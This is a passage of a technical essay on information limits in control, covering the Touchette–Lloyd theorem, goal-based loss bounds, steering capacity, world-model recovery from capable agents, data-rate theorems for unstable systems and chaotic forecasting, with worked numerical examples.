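With 16 cells, the particle's position starts with 4 bits of entropy. A blind agent that always compresses the left half succeeds half the time and reduces the entropy by 1.17 bits. A sighted agent always compresses the half that contains the particle, so the particle ends up in one of the two end cells with equal probability, and the entropy falls by 3 bits, to 1. The sensor gave the sighted agent only one bit, yet that agent removed 1.83 bits more entropy than the blind one. Touchette finds such an apparent violation whenever the box has more than six cells.

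The comparison used the wrong blind agent. If the particle starts somewhere in the left half, with 3 bits of entropy, compressing that half removes all 3 bits without any sensing. The blind term is at least 3 bits, so the theorem allows entropy to drop by at least 4 bits. The one bit from the sensor helps so much because it turns the original distribution into one on which the piston always works.

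Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how much more an agent can reduce entropy than the best blind agent in the most favourable situation. Their summary, that each bit of information allows at most one additional bit of entropy reduction, holds only in that sense. With one bit of information, an agent may gain much more than one bit over a blind agent in the same situation. Touchette points out that, for a particular agent, the maximum can be restricted to the initial distribution and the distributions P(x|a) that its sensing produces. This can give a tighter limit, but finding it requires knowing the agent's policy.

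### Guessing a five-bit string

*Proof Explained* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible.

A blind player can do no better than enter a fixed string other than 00000, such as 11111. This slightly lowers the entropy, because the computer now outputs 00000 in two cases out of 32 and never outputs 11111. A player who sees the first few bits of the computer's string can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

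| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | certain | 0 bits |

The first bit lowers the entropy by only 0.09 bits and the fifth by 2.83. The player needs the whole string to be sure of a match, so each bit helps more when the player already has the others. Information doesn't help a player who uses it badly, and someone who sees all five bits but enters the opposite string never gets a match.

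The blind term in this game is 1 bit. A blind player achieves this drop by entering 11111 when the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. *Proof Explained* proves that no other starting distribution allows a larger drop.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much an agent knew. Suppose an observer sees the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. Subtracting the blind term of 1 bit shows that the player's entries carried at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string. This bound is valid but weak, since the player used 4 bits. An observer who also knows which strings the player entered can skip step 4 of the proof and raise the bound to 3.06 bits. Testing the same player on strings that all end in 1 gives a bound of 3 bits, because the player then matches every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy.

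Less forgiving dynamics make the inference stronger. Suppose that after a mismatch the computer outputs a random string other than 00000. The blind term is then zero, and the test with strings ending in 1 shows that the player used at least 4 bits, which is the exact amount used. This version also shows again why the comparison can't give both players the same start. If the computer's string is equally likely to be 11111 or 10101, a player who sees which it is removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind player facing the same two strings raises the entropy by 2.48 bits. A same-start rule would then require the sighted player to raise it by at least 1.48 bits, but that player lowers it by 1 bit.

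### When structure replaces sensing

On the wrapping board, a fixed sequence of moves shifts the robot by the same amount from every cell, so it cannot reduce the entropy of the robot's position, whatever the initial distribution. The blind term is therefore zero. If we treat the whole sequence of moves as one action, the theorem becomes ΔH ≤ I(X;A), and moving a robot from an unknown cell to a chosen one takes at least 6 bits of information. A robot that can sense only its row gets 3 bits. It can reach a chosen row, but it will still be equally likely to be in any of the eight columns.

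On the walled board, the blind policy of seven moves left and seven down drives the robot into a corner. This removes all 6 bits, so the blind term is 6 bits. No policy can remove more, so the theorem implies nothing about the robot's information. From the corner, the robot can also reach any cell it chooses without using a sensor, by making a fixed series of moves such as three right and two up.

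The walls do what a sensor would otherwise have to do. Touchette illustrates the same contrast with a railway example adapted from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A signalman needs 3 bits of information per train to correctly set a junction that can connect only one of eight incoming tracks at a time, but he needs none if the junction lets trains through from every track. A toaster likewise browns bread without detecting whether it contains any.

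Relying on structure instead of sensing takes more time. A robot that knows its cell on the walled board can reach any other in at most 14 moves, while a blind robot may need 28. If the blind robot has only two moves and could be in any cell, its best policy is to move towards the same wall twice, which removes only 0.59 bits of uncertainty about its position.

Success alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent knows much about its surroundings. A robot that always reaches the same corner may have an accurate map, or it may keep driving until it hits two walls. To tell the difference, an observer must first work out how much the best policy could achieve in that environment without sensing.

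### How much reward a sensor allows

In most tasks, some states matter more than others, but entropy doesn't reflect this difference. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) therefore derives upper limits on the expected reward a robot can earn with a given sensor. The limits hold for every policy, however large its neural network and however much computation it uses.

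For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, let R be the best expected reward from a fixed action, and let I be the information that the sensor reading carries about the state. The best achievable reward is then at most the largest p for which

p log₂(p/R) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − R)) ≤ I.

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and R. The limit comes from comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which the sensor's readings are independent of the state. In the imaginary world, no policy earns more than R. The divergence between the two worlds is I, and looking only at the reward cannot increase it, so I limits how much the rewards in the two worlds can differ.

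Suppose the traveller at the fork, whose chance of success was 0.5, finds a signpost that is wrong one time in ten. The sign provides 0.53 bits of information, so by the formula her chance of success can be at most 0.9. She reaches this limit by following the sign.

The limit can also be far above what a particular sensor allows, because it counts bits without regard to what they are about. Suppose a robot could be in any of 64 cells and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the one displacement that takes it home. Its blind reward is 1/64, and with 3 bits of information the limit is about 0.65. Here are three sensors that all provide 3 bits:

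- A sensor that reports the robot's row lets it succeed 12.5% of the time.
- A sensor that reports the exact cell half the time, and otherwise gives no reading, lets it succeed 51% of the time.
- A sensor that names the right cell 65% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, lets it reach the limit.

For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the formula at the last step and work backwards. They test the method on three problems and compare the limits it gives with what actual policies achieve.

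The first example is a corridor of five cells. From left to right, it has two ordinary cells, the goal, another ordinary cell and a lava cell. The robot starts in any cell except the lava and collects a reward at each of five steps: 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. Without any sensing, the robot can reach the goal from every start by moving left, right, right, because the wall on the left stops it. This sequence earns 3.425 on average, while a robot that knew its cell could earn 4.1. For a sensor that reports cells at random, the method gives a limit of 3.5, slightly more than the robot earns without sensing. The limit takes about 0.2 seconds to compute, and the exact optimum takes about 20 seconds.

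In the second problem, a robot slides along the ground to stay beneath a falling ball. The ball is equally likely to drift left or right, so no policy works well without sensing. Majumdar and colleagues vary the amount of noise in the robot's estimate of the ball's position and velocity. Above a certain level of noise, the limit on reward is lower than the reward an ordinary controller earns with a perfect sensor, which proves that the noise itself reduces the reward the robot can earn.

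In the third problem, a robot must choose one of ten manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed obstacles. Its depth sensor measures distances along a number of rays and sometimes misses an obstacle. With 5 rays, the probability of avoiding a collision is at most 0.79 under any policy (this limit was calculated using random sampling and holds with 95% confidence). A neural network with a 50-ray sensor achieves about 0.86. Better software therefore cannot achieve a success rate of 0.85 with the 5-ray sensor.

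The method requires a finite set of actions and an accurate model of the sensor, and it takes a lot of computation over long horizons because it has to go through every sequence of actions. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, identify a more basic weakness: the method measures the sensor's information as if the robot were not using feedback. Without feedback the state may drift widely, and a reading then carries a lot of information. A good controller keeps the state close to its target, where a reading carries less, so the older limits are loosest when feedback works best. If the sensor's error has a variance of 1, for instance, a reading carries 3.3 bits when the state has a variance of 100, but only half a bit when the state has a variance of 1.

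One way to bound a controller's performance is to suppose that its cost is at most J, where a lower cost means better performance. The state must then stay fairly close to its target, which limits the information that the sensor can supply. That limit implies a minimum cost, and if this minimum is higher than J, no controller can achieve J. The smallest J that this test doesn't rule out is a lower limit on every controller's cost, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

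This approach also handles continuous actions and costs with no upper limit. On a simple linear problem with a known solution, the new limit is more than 80% of the true minimum cost when sensor noise is moderate. Pacelli and Theodorou also tested it on a tracking task for a simulated car. A limit based on the car's motion without feedback ruled out nothing, while the new one remained informative at every level of sensor noise.

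## How much information it takes to hit a chosen target

A robot that always drives into the lava at the end of its corridor reduces entropy as much as one that always reaches the goal, so the Touchette–Lloyd theorem applies to both in the same way. Calculating how much information an agent needs to reach its goal requires a measure that takes the goal into account.

### Distance from a goal

For a variable with N possible values, entropy equals log₂ N minus the KL divergence from the variable's distribution to the uniform one. An agent that lowers entropy therefore moves the outcome's distribution away from uniform, while an agent with a goal moves it towards a particular distribution it has chosen.

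Let q(y|x) be the probability that the agent wants outcome y to have when the world is in state x. Usually q gives all its probability to one outcome, but it can be spread out. A poker player with a pair of nines may want to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. If P(y|x) is the probability that the outcome actually has under the agent's policy, the policy's *loss* is

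L = Σ P(x) D(q(·|x) ‖ P(·|x)),

the divergence from goal to result, averaged over states. When the agent wants a single outcome and achieves it with probability s in some state, the divergence in that state is log₂(1/s). Certain success costs nothing, success half the time costs 1 bit, and a state in which the agent never succeeds makes the loss infinite.

The comparison is with a blind version of the same agent, which takes each action as often as the agent does overall but pays no attention to the state. Call its loss L₀. Write I for I(X;A), the information that the agent's actions carry about the state, and c for log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely state. Then, in bits,

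L₀ ≤ L + I + 2√(L × I) + 0.59 c√L.

The first two terms follow the pattern of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem: acting on information lowers the loss by at most the amount of information. The other two are a correction for agents that sometimes miss. The proof has three steps:

1. In state x, replacing the agent by its blind version raises the loss by Σ q log₂(P/P₀), where P₀ is the blind version's distribution of outcomes.
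2. If the agent meets its goal exactly, q equals P, and the sum is the divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. This can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions of actions, because the policy affects the outcome only through the action. Averaged over states, the divergence between the actions is I.
3. If the agent misses, Σ (q − P) log₂(P/P₀) is left over. The blind version takes every action at least P(x) times as often as the agent does in state x, so P/P₀ is at most 1/P(x). This limits the contribution of outcomes that the agent produces too rarely and gives the term with c. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the contribution of outcomes that it produces too often and gives the term with √(L × I).

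Both correction terms are zero when L is zero, which leaves I ≥ L₀. An agent that always achieves its goal exactly must therefore have at least as many bits of information as its blind version has bits of loss. The best blind policy's loss is no greater than the blind version's, so it is also a lower bound on the information.

### An umbrella and six faults

Suppose it rains on half of all days. An agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and it succeeds if it goes out suitably equipped for the weather. The best blind policy is to toss a coin between the two ways of going out, which has a loss of 1 bit. (Always taking the umbrella succeeds just as often overall, but it fails on every dry day, so its loss is infinite.)

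An agent that succeeds on 99% of wet days and 99% of dry days has a loss of 0.0145 bits. By the formula with c = 1, its actions carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the weather. If its only mistakes are going out wrongly equipped, the actual amount is 0.92 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show that the agent needs any information here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the agent's success or failure has 0.08 bits, a drop of 0.92 bits. But a blind agent that stays at home every day is certain to fail, so its outcome has no entropy and the drop is the whole bit. Since the theorem allows for what a blind agent can do, it permits a drop of 0.92 bits without any information.

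The same agent shows why the formula needs a correction. Its blind version tosses a coin and loses 1 bit. Acting on 0.92 bits of information lowers that loss by 0.985 bits, which is more than the information used.

A second example has more actions. A service can break down through any of six equally likely faults, and an engineer has five repairs:

| Repair | Faults it mends |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
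| B | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 |
| D | 4 and 5 |
| E | 5 and 6 |

The best blind policy picks A, C or E with equal probability. It fixes each fault one time in three, so its loss is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An engineer therefore needs at least 1.58 bits of information about the fault to always choose a repair that works. That amount is also enough, because she only has to find out which of the three pairs the fault is in.

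Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives a weaker bound. The engineer reduces the entropy from 2.58 bits to zero. But each repair leaves four faults unfixed, and a blind engineer who always makes that repair when those four are equally likely is certain to fail. Because the outcome is certain, the blind engineer also reduces the entropy to zero, removing 2 bits. The theorem therefore shows only that the first engineer had at least 2.58 − 2 = 0.58 bits of information about the fault.

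The goal-based bound is also easier to calculate. Finding the blind term in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem means considering every possible starting distribution, whereas a simple repeated calculation finds the smallest blind loss. It starts with all five repairs equally likely, which gives a loss of 1.66 bits. Each round then shifts probability towards repairs that mend the faults the current policy seldom mends. After one round, A and E each have a probability of 25%, the other three have about 17% each, and the loss is 1.62 bits. After T rounds, the loss is at most (log₂ 5)/T bits above the minimum. The method works for any goal that the agent has some chance of achieving from every state.

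The comparison agent can also have some information of its own. If it has heard a weather forecast, for example, the bound applies to what the first agent's actions reveal about the weather beyond the forecast.

### How much control one observed bit can unlock

The engineer has a single fixed goal, but we can also measure an agent's control by how many different goals it could carry out. Suppose someone assigns the agent a goal G at random, independently of the state of the world. The agent then makes an observation O and takes an action A, which together with O determines the outcome Y, perhaps with some noise. The agent's *steering capacity* is the largest value of I(G;Y) over all policies, where I(G;Y) is the number of bits about the goal that a person could learn from the outcome alone, without seeing what the agent saw. For an agent that can't observe anything, steering capacity is the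 ordinary channel capacity from its actions to the outcome.

For the agent that can flip a random bit or leave it alone, the outcome is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the bit and the action, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The agent's steering capacity is zero if it can't see the bit and 1 bit if it can, so observing one bit adds one bit of control.

Observing N bits can add more than N bits of steering capacity. Suppose a machine is locked with a random 50-bit password. The agent enters a guess at the password along with a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the machine outputs the message. Otherwise, it outputs a million zeros.

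An agent that knows nothing about the password gets its message through with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Its steering capacity is about a million bits times this probability, or roughly a billionth of a bit. If the agent reads the password, which takes 50 bits of observation, it can output any message it likes, and its steering capacity rises to a million bits.

If the password is only one bit long, an agent that guesses it gets its message through half the time and has a steering capacity of about 500,000 bits. Seeing the password doubles that. The message can be any length, so there is no limit to how much steering capacity one observed bit can add.

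### One message or any message

This result measures something different from the earlier bounds, in which a bit of information was worth about one bit, so the two don't conflict. The table shows both measures for an agent that knows part of the password and guesses the rest. The chosen message can be anything except a million zeros.

| Password bits known | Chance of producing one chosen message | Loss for that message | Steering capacity |
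|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 bits | a billionth of a bit |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 25 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 40 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | about 980 bits |
| 49 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | about 500,000 bits |
| 50 | certain | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The loss is measured for one particular message. The best blind policy guesses the password at random and loses 50 bits, so an agent needs at least 50 bits of information about the machine to be certain of producing its chosen message. The password provides exactly 50. The length of the message doesn't matter, because the agent already knows which message it wants.

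Steering capacity concerns all the messages the agent could have produced, of which there are 2^1,000,000. The million bits in the output come from the goal that someone assigned to the agent, and they carry no information about the password. The agent needs 50 bits about the world to open the channel, and it can then send as much as the channel holds.

Each further bit of the password the agent learns lowers the loss by one bit and doubles the steering capacity, so the first bit adds about a billionth of a bit of capacity and the last adds half a million bits.

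An agent also doesn't need a high steering capacity to achieve a particular goal. If it wants the machine to output a million zeros, it can enter zeros as its message with any guess and succeed every time. Entering zeros makes the output completely predictable, so even a blind agent can remove all 50 bits of uncertainty that the password contributed. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore implies nothing about an agent that opens the lock.

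### Leverage needs a lock

Observing a few bits can give an agent this much control only where the world already contains something like a lock, and the agent doesn't choose which key opens it. The ten digits that open Maisy's safe are worth whatever the safe contains, but only because somebody built the safe and filled it.

The agent must also know how the lock works, and the 50 bits don't include this knowledge. A thief who has the password of the richest player in an online game can do very little with it if they have never heard of the game. In the calculations above, the agent knows the machine's rules from the start.

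Counting the rules as information reduces the apparent leverage, though it may not remove it. In a world of about a billion bits, the laws could be a list of gates, each of which swaps two bits if two control bits are both 1. Specifying one location takes 30 bits, so specifying a gate's four locations takes 120 bits. A lock that swaps a million-bit message into place needs a million gates. Listing them one by one takes 120 million bits, far more than the lock lets an agent control.

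But the gates may follow a pattern. A rule such as "if these two bits are 1, swap this block with that one" takes about 140 bits to state, and an agent that knows such a rule controls a million bits with a few hundred bits of knowledge. How much an agent can gain from a little information therefore depends on how regular the world is.

An agent that doesn't know all the rules loses control over time. Suppose it doesn't know one gate in ten, and each unknown gate acts on bits chosen at random. Some of these gates will scramble bits that the agent's plan depends on. In a world of a billion bits, only about 37% of the bits it relies on will still be intact after ten billion gates have acted. Even an agent that knows all the rules may be unable to open a lock if finding the key takes too much computation.

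### What an agent must know to meet many goals

The bounds above concern information about the state of a world whose rules are given. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know about those rules. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, one can recover an accurate model of its environment from its behaviour.

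A model here means an estimate of every transition probability, that is, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- From any state, some sequence of actions has a chance of leading to any other.
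- The agent always sees the current state.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions using a deterministic policy. A goal is a series of steps that the agent must complete in order, each either now, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs successfully or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest alternative.

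A *failure rate* of δ means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

An observer who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

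|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices between two bets. Suppose a robot on a partly slippery floor succeeds 70% of the time when it tries to move right from one cell. The observer gives it the goal of either moving up first and then succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts at the slippery move, or moving down first and then succeeding more than k times. The robot returns to the cell between attempts. Its first action shows which bet it has chosen.

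The second alternative is more likely to work when k is small, and the first when k is large. The observer raises k step by step and notes where the robot changes its choice. An optimal robot switches at 70, the median number of successes. The observer divides by 100 to get the probability that the slippery move succeeds, 0.7, without ever seeing the robot attempt it.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to work as the better one. This is true only when k is between 68 and 71, so the robot must switch at a value of k from 68 to 72, and the estimate is off by at most 0.02.

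The general formula is looser but covers every case. With 100 attempts, the goal has a depth of 201, and the error in the robot's model can be at most 0.046 if the robot is optimal and 0.065 if its failure rate is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.9 the limit is 0.145, but making the goals ten times as deep lowers it to about 0.046. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if its failure rate does not rise on very long tasks.

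Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the formula at depth 201 allows an error of 0.003 even for an optimal agent. This error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The formula allows no error for transitions that always or never happen.

The agent needs no model for goals that concern only the next moment. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's policy for such goals gives no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

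### How far the result extends

Few real agents have a low failure rate on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate over a set of test goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) checks the model one transition at a time, which suits an agent that is competent in only part of its environment.

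*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to randomised policies with a failure rate below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can offer a choice between an unbroken run of successes and one of failures. On the slippery floor, an optimal robot prefers three successes in a row (34%) to a single failure (30%), but prefers that failure to four successes in a row (24%). Such choices narrow down the probability of success, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound.

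The extension to agents that can't fully see the state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that moves at random will eventually return to the slippery cell and retry the move, as often as the goal requires, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice. Such a robot may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. As Cifuentes points out, the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

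The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. A large table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. One way to test an agent's understanding is to remove an action it doesn't need. For example, a Rubik's cube solver that can no longer turn one face clockwise can turn it anticlockwise three times instead. If it gets stuck, it understood the cube less well than its earlier success suggested.

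The method also depends on the observer knowing the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The agent must also know which goal it has. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must work out their task from experience, so any information about the world has to be in their memory.

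The theorem depends heavily on its requirement of many goals. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby concluded in their *good regulator theorem* that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that their result shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must be deterministic. The "model" could then be a policy that takes the same action in every state, such as a robot's policy of driving left until it meets a wall.

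An agent with only one goal needs much less information than a full model of its environment contains. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing the best policy for a single reward function. They assume that the observer initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely, and that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With N states and m actions, there are m^N such policies. Swapping the effects of actions in an environment changes which policy is best, and this symmetry means that each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Seeing the best policy therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/m^N of the environments, which provides exactly N log₂ m bits.

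This holds for any reward function that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. The result excludes environments where several policies tie for best, as they can on the robot's walled board, because these have probability zero under the observer's assumption. For 64 states and five actions, the policy provides about 149 bits. A complete model of the same environment consists of 20,160 independent probabilities.

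## Keeping control of unstable and chaotic systems

A robot that knows its cell on the wrapping board can keep track of its position by counting its moves, without looking again, because no move increases the distance between two possible positions. A person balancing a broom on one palm has to keep looking, because even a tiny error in judging the tilt would otherwise grow until the broom fell.

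Suppose a quantity x triples at every step, and the agent can then add to it or subtract from it. The agent measures x once, to within a millionth of a metre. After 12 steps it knows x only to within half a metre, and after 13 to within 1.6 metres. A measurement a thousand times finer delays this by about six steps, so the agent has to keep measuring to stay in control.

### The data-rate theorem

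The *data-rate theorem* gives the number of bits per step that an agent needs to control an unstable system. The simplest case is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t),

where u is the agent's action and |a| is greater than 1, so x runs away from zero if the agent does nothing. The agent can choose any u, but at each step it receives only R bits about x. Let L be the width of the interval in which x could lie.

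1. With R bits, a sensor can send one of 2^R messages. At best, these tell the agent which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains x, which leaves a width of L/2^R. If the parts are unequal, at least one is wider than this.
2. The dynamics multiply the width by |a|.
3. The action shifts the whole interval without changing its width.

The new width is |a|L/2^R, so the uncertainty shrinks only if R is greater than log₂|a|. Below that rate, the uncertainty grows whatever the agent does. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives the same threshold, because entropy here rises by log₂|a| bits per step under blind actions.

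Now let a be 3 and add a disturbance that can fall anywhere in a range of width w. The new width is 3L/2^R + w. With one bit per step, an interval of width 4w grows to 7w, then 11.5w, then 18.25w, and keeps growing without limit. With two bits, an interval of width 4w stays at 4w, because the new width is 3w + w, and any other width approaches 4w over time. With three bits, the width approaches 1.6w. No number of bits can bring it below w, because each disturbance arrives after the measurement.

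The threshold for a = 3 is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is exactly what three possible messages provide. But with three messages the width grows by w at every step, so the agent needs a fourth. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the smallest sufficient number of messages is a, rounded down, plus one. For any a from 1 up to but not including 2, two messages, or one bit per step, are therefore enough.

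The proof also covers disturbances with no maximum size, as long as very large ones are rare enough. A fixed way of dividing up the interval fails here, because eventually a shock throws x so far outside the interval that the agent can't recover. In the one-bit scheme, most messages report whether x is positive or negative, but at scheduled times the message reports whether x is still inside the interval. If it isn't, the agent stops acting and multiplies the interval's width by a large constant at each step until x is inside again. Earlier schemes reserved an extra message for "out of range", but a one-bit sensor has only two messages and needs both to report the sign of x.

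For a system in continuous time, the requirement is measured in bits per second. If a weight sits on top of a light stick one metre long, a small tilt grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.32 seconds, so balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits per second. A ten-centimetre stick takes at least 14 bits per second, which is one reason a broom is easier to balance than a pencil.

A system with several state variables can stretch in some directions and shrink in others. The stretching factors are the sizes of the *eigenvalues* λ of its matrix A, and the agent needs more than

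Σ log₂|λ|

bits per step, where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues, those with |λ| above 1. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, review proofs of this result under many definitions of stability. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the threshold is log₂ 4.5, or about 2.17 bits. The shrinking direction needs no bits, but it doesn't lower the total either, since precise knowledge of one component is no help with another.

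### When messages go missing

Whether an agent can keep control over an unreliable channel depends on more than the channel's capacity. Communicating near capacity can require long coded messages, and errors grow while the agent waits for these messages to arrive.

Suppose a channel loses 40% of messages at random, but each message that gets through can hold any number of bits, so the channel's capacity is unlimited. If x doubles at each step, a run of d losses multiplies the error by 2^d and has a probability of 0.4^d. The product, 0.8^d, shrinks as d grows, so the agent can keep the average error bounded. But for the squared error the product is 4^d × 0.4^d, or 1.6^d, which grows with d, so no policy can keep the average squared error bounded.

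Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, therefore use a stricter measure. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the bits sent so far, and the probability that it is still wrong about any bit at least d steps old must fall at least as fast as 2^(−αd). The *anytime capacity* for a given α is the highest rate at which the channel can meet this condition. To keep the average of |x|^η bounded, an agent needs a rate above log₂|λ| and an α above η log₂|λ|. A mistake that lasts d steps grows by a factor of |λ|^d, and its contribution to |x|^η grows by |λ|^(ηd), so the probability of the mistake must fall faster than that.

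In one example, a channel carries one bit per step and loses 40% of them, and the sender learns which ones were lost. Its ordinary capacity is 0.6 bits per step. An agent uses the channel to control two separate quantities, one growing by 27% per step and the other by 4%, which together need 0.39 bits per step. The agent must keep the average cube of the error bounded. If all bits are treated alike, the channel can carry only 0.38 bits per step at the reliability that the faster-growing quantity requires, so the agent fails. It succeeds if the sender sends that quantity's bits first.

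### Staying inside a chosen set

Stopping x from running away is often not enough, because an agent may have to keep it within a particular range. To hold an interval of width L against a disturbance of width w, |a|L/2^R + w must be no more than L. The agent therefore needs

R ≥ log₂(|a|L/(L − w)).

For a = 3 and L = 4w this is 2 bits, and it approaches log₂ 3 as the permitted range gets wider.

Even a stable system can need a steady supply of bits. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, give the example of a quantity that halves at every step, with a disturbance of up to 3 in either direction and actions of up to 1. Without control, it never leaves the range from −6 to 6 once inside. Suppose the agent must keep it between −4 and 4. From 4 the agent has to push down, because the quantity halves to 2 and the disturbance could then raise it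 to 5. From −4 it has to push up for the same reason. The formula, with a = 1/2, L = 8 and w = 6, gives one bit per step. One bit is also enough, because the agent can push down whenever the quantity is positive and up whenever it is negative.

In a nonlinear system the stretching varies from place to place, so there is no single factor a. Control theorists instead count action sequences. Suppose an agent must keep the state inside a set Q for τ steps, and let r(τ) be the size of the smallest collection of action sequences that includes a successful one for every starting state in Q. The *invariance entropy* is the rate at which log₂ r(τ) grows per step. An agent that receives R bits per step can get at most 2^(Rτ) different series of messages, so it can choose among at most that many action sequences. R must therefore be at least the invariance entropy. If x triples at each step, each further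 step shrinks the interval of starting values for which a given sequence works by a factor of three. The number of sequences needed grows as 3^τ, so the invariance entropy is log₂ 3 bits per step, as before.

*Topological feedback entropy*, an older concept from 2004, gives essentially the same number by tracking how finely the agent must distinguish starting states. Hagihara and Nair (2012), in *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy*, extend it to agents that see only part of the state and to systems whose behaviour changes abruptly at certain points. Their version lets the state leave the target set as long as it returns at regular intervals, which gives an agent with a partial view time to work out where it is.

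Disturbances make fixed sequences of actions useless, because the right action depends on shocks that haven't happened when the sequence is chosen. Rungger and Zamani's *invariance feedback entropy* therefore counts the cases that the agent must tell apart at each step. In their smallest example, a machine has two acceptable states, each with a different safe action, and after a safe action it may end up in either, so the agent needs one new bit of information at every step to keep the machine in an acceptable state.

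If shocks have no maximum size, no agent can stay inside a bounded set forever. Kawan and Yüksel therefore count the control sequences needed to stay inside for a given fraction of the time with a given probability. Their limit depends on where the system spends its time, because errors grow more in some places than in others. Yang and Liberzon (2025), in *Topological entropy of nonlinear time-varying systems*, bound the entropy of uncontrolled systems whose rules change over time. In one of their examples, the same set of starting states has zero entropy if the clock starts at time 0, but 2.5 bits per unit of time if it starts one unit earlier. They note that researchers have worked out what such entropies imply for control only in special cases.

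### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Unlike an unstable linear system, whose state grows without limit, a *chaotic* system stays within bounds. But trajectories that start close together separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as the bounds allow. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast they separate. For a system x(n+1) = f(x(n)), it is the long-run average of log₂|f′(x)| along a trajectory, where |f′(x)| is the factor by which one step stretches a small error at x. An exponent of 1 means that errors double at each step on average, so a forecaster loses one bit of precision per step.

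The simplest case doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. A measurement good to one part in 2²⁰, about a million, gives the first 20 digits. After 20 steps they are all gone, and the forecaster knows nothing about where the number is. Forecasting 40 steps ahead requires a measurement a million times finer. In general, the forecast horizon in steps is about the number of bits in the measurement divided by the Lyapunov exponent in bits per step.

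Forecasting and control therefore place different demands on a sensor. An agent needs 20 bits at the start to predict this system 20 steps ahead, but only a little more than one bit at every step to hold it near a chosen point. An agent that receives two bits per step can keep the system under control indefinitely, even though it may not be able to usefully predict where the system would be in five steps without control.

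### Controlling the logistic map

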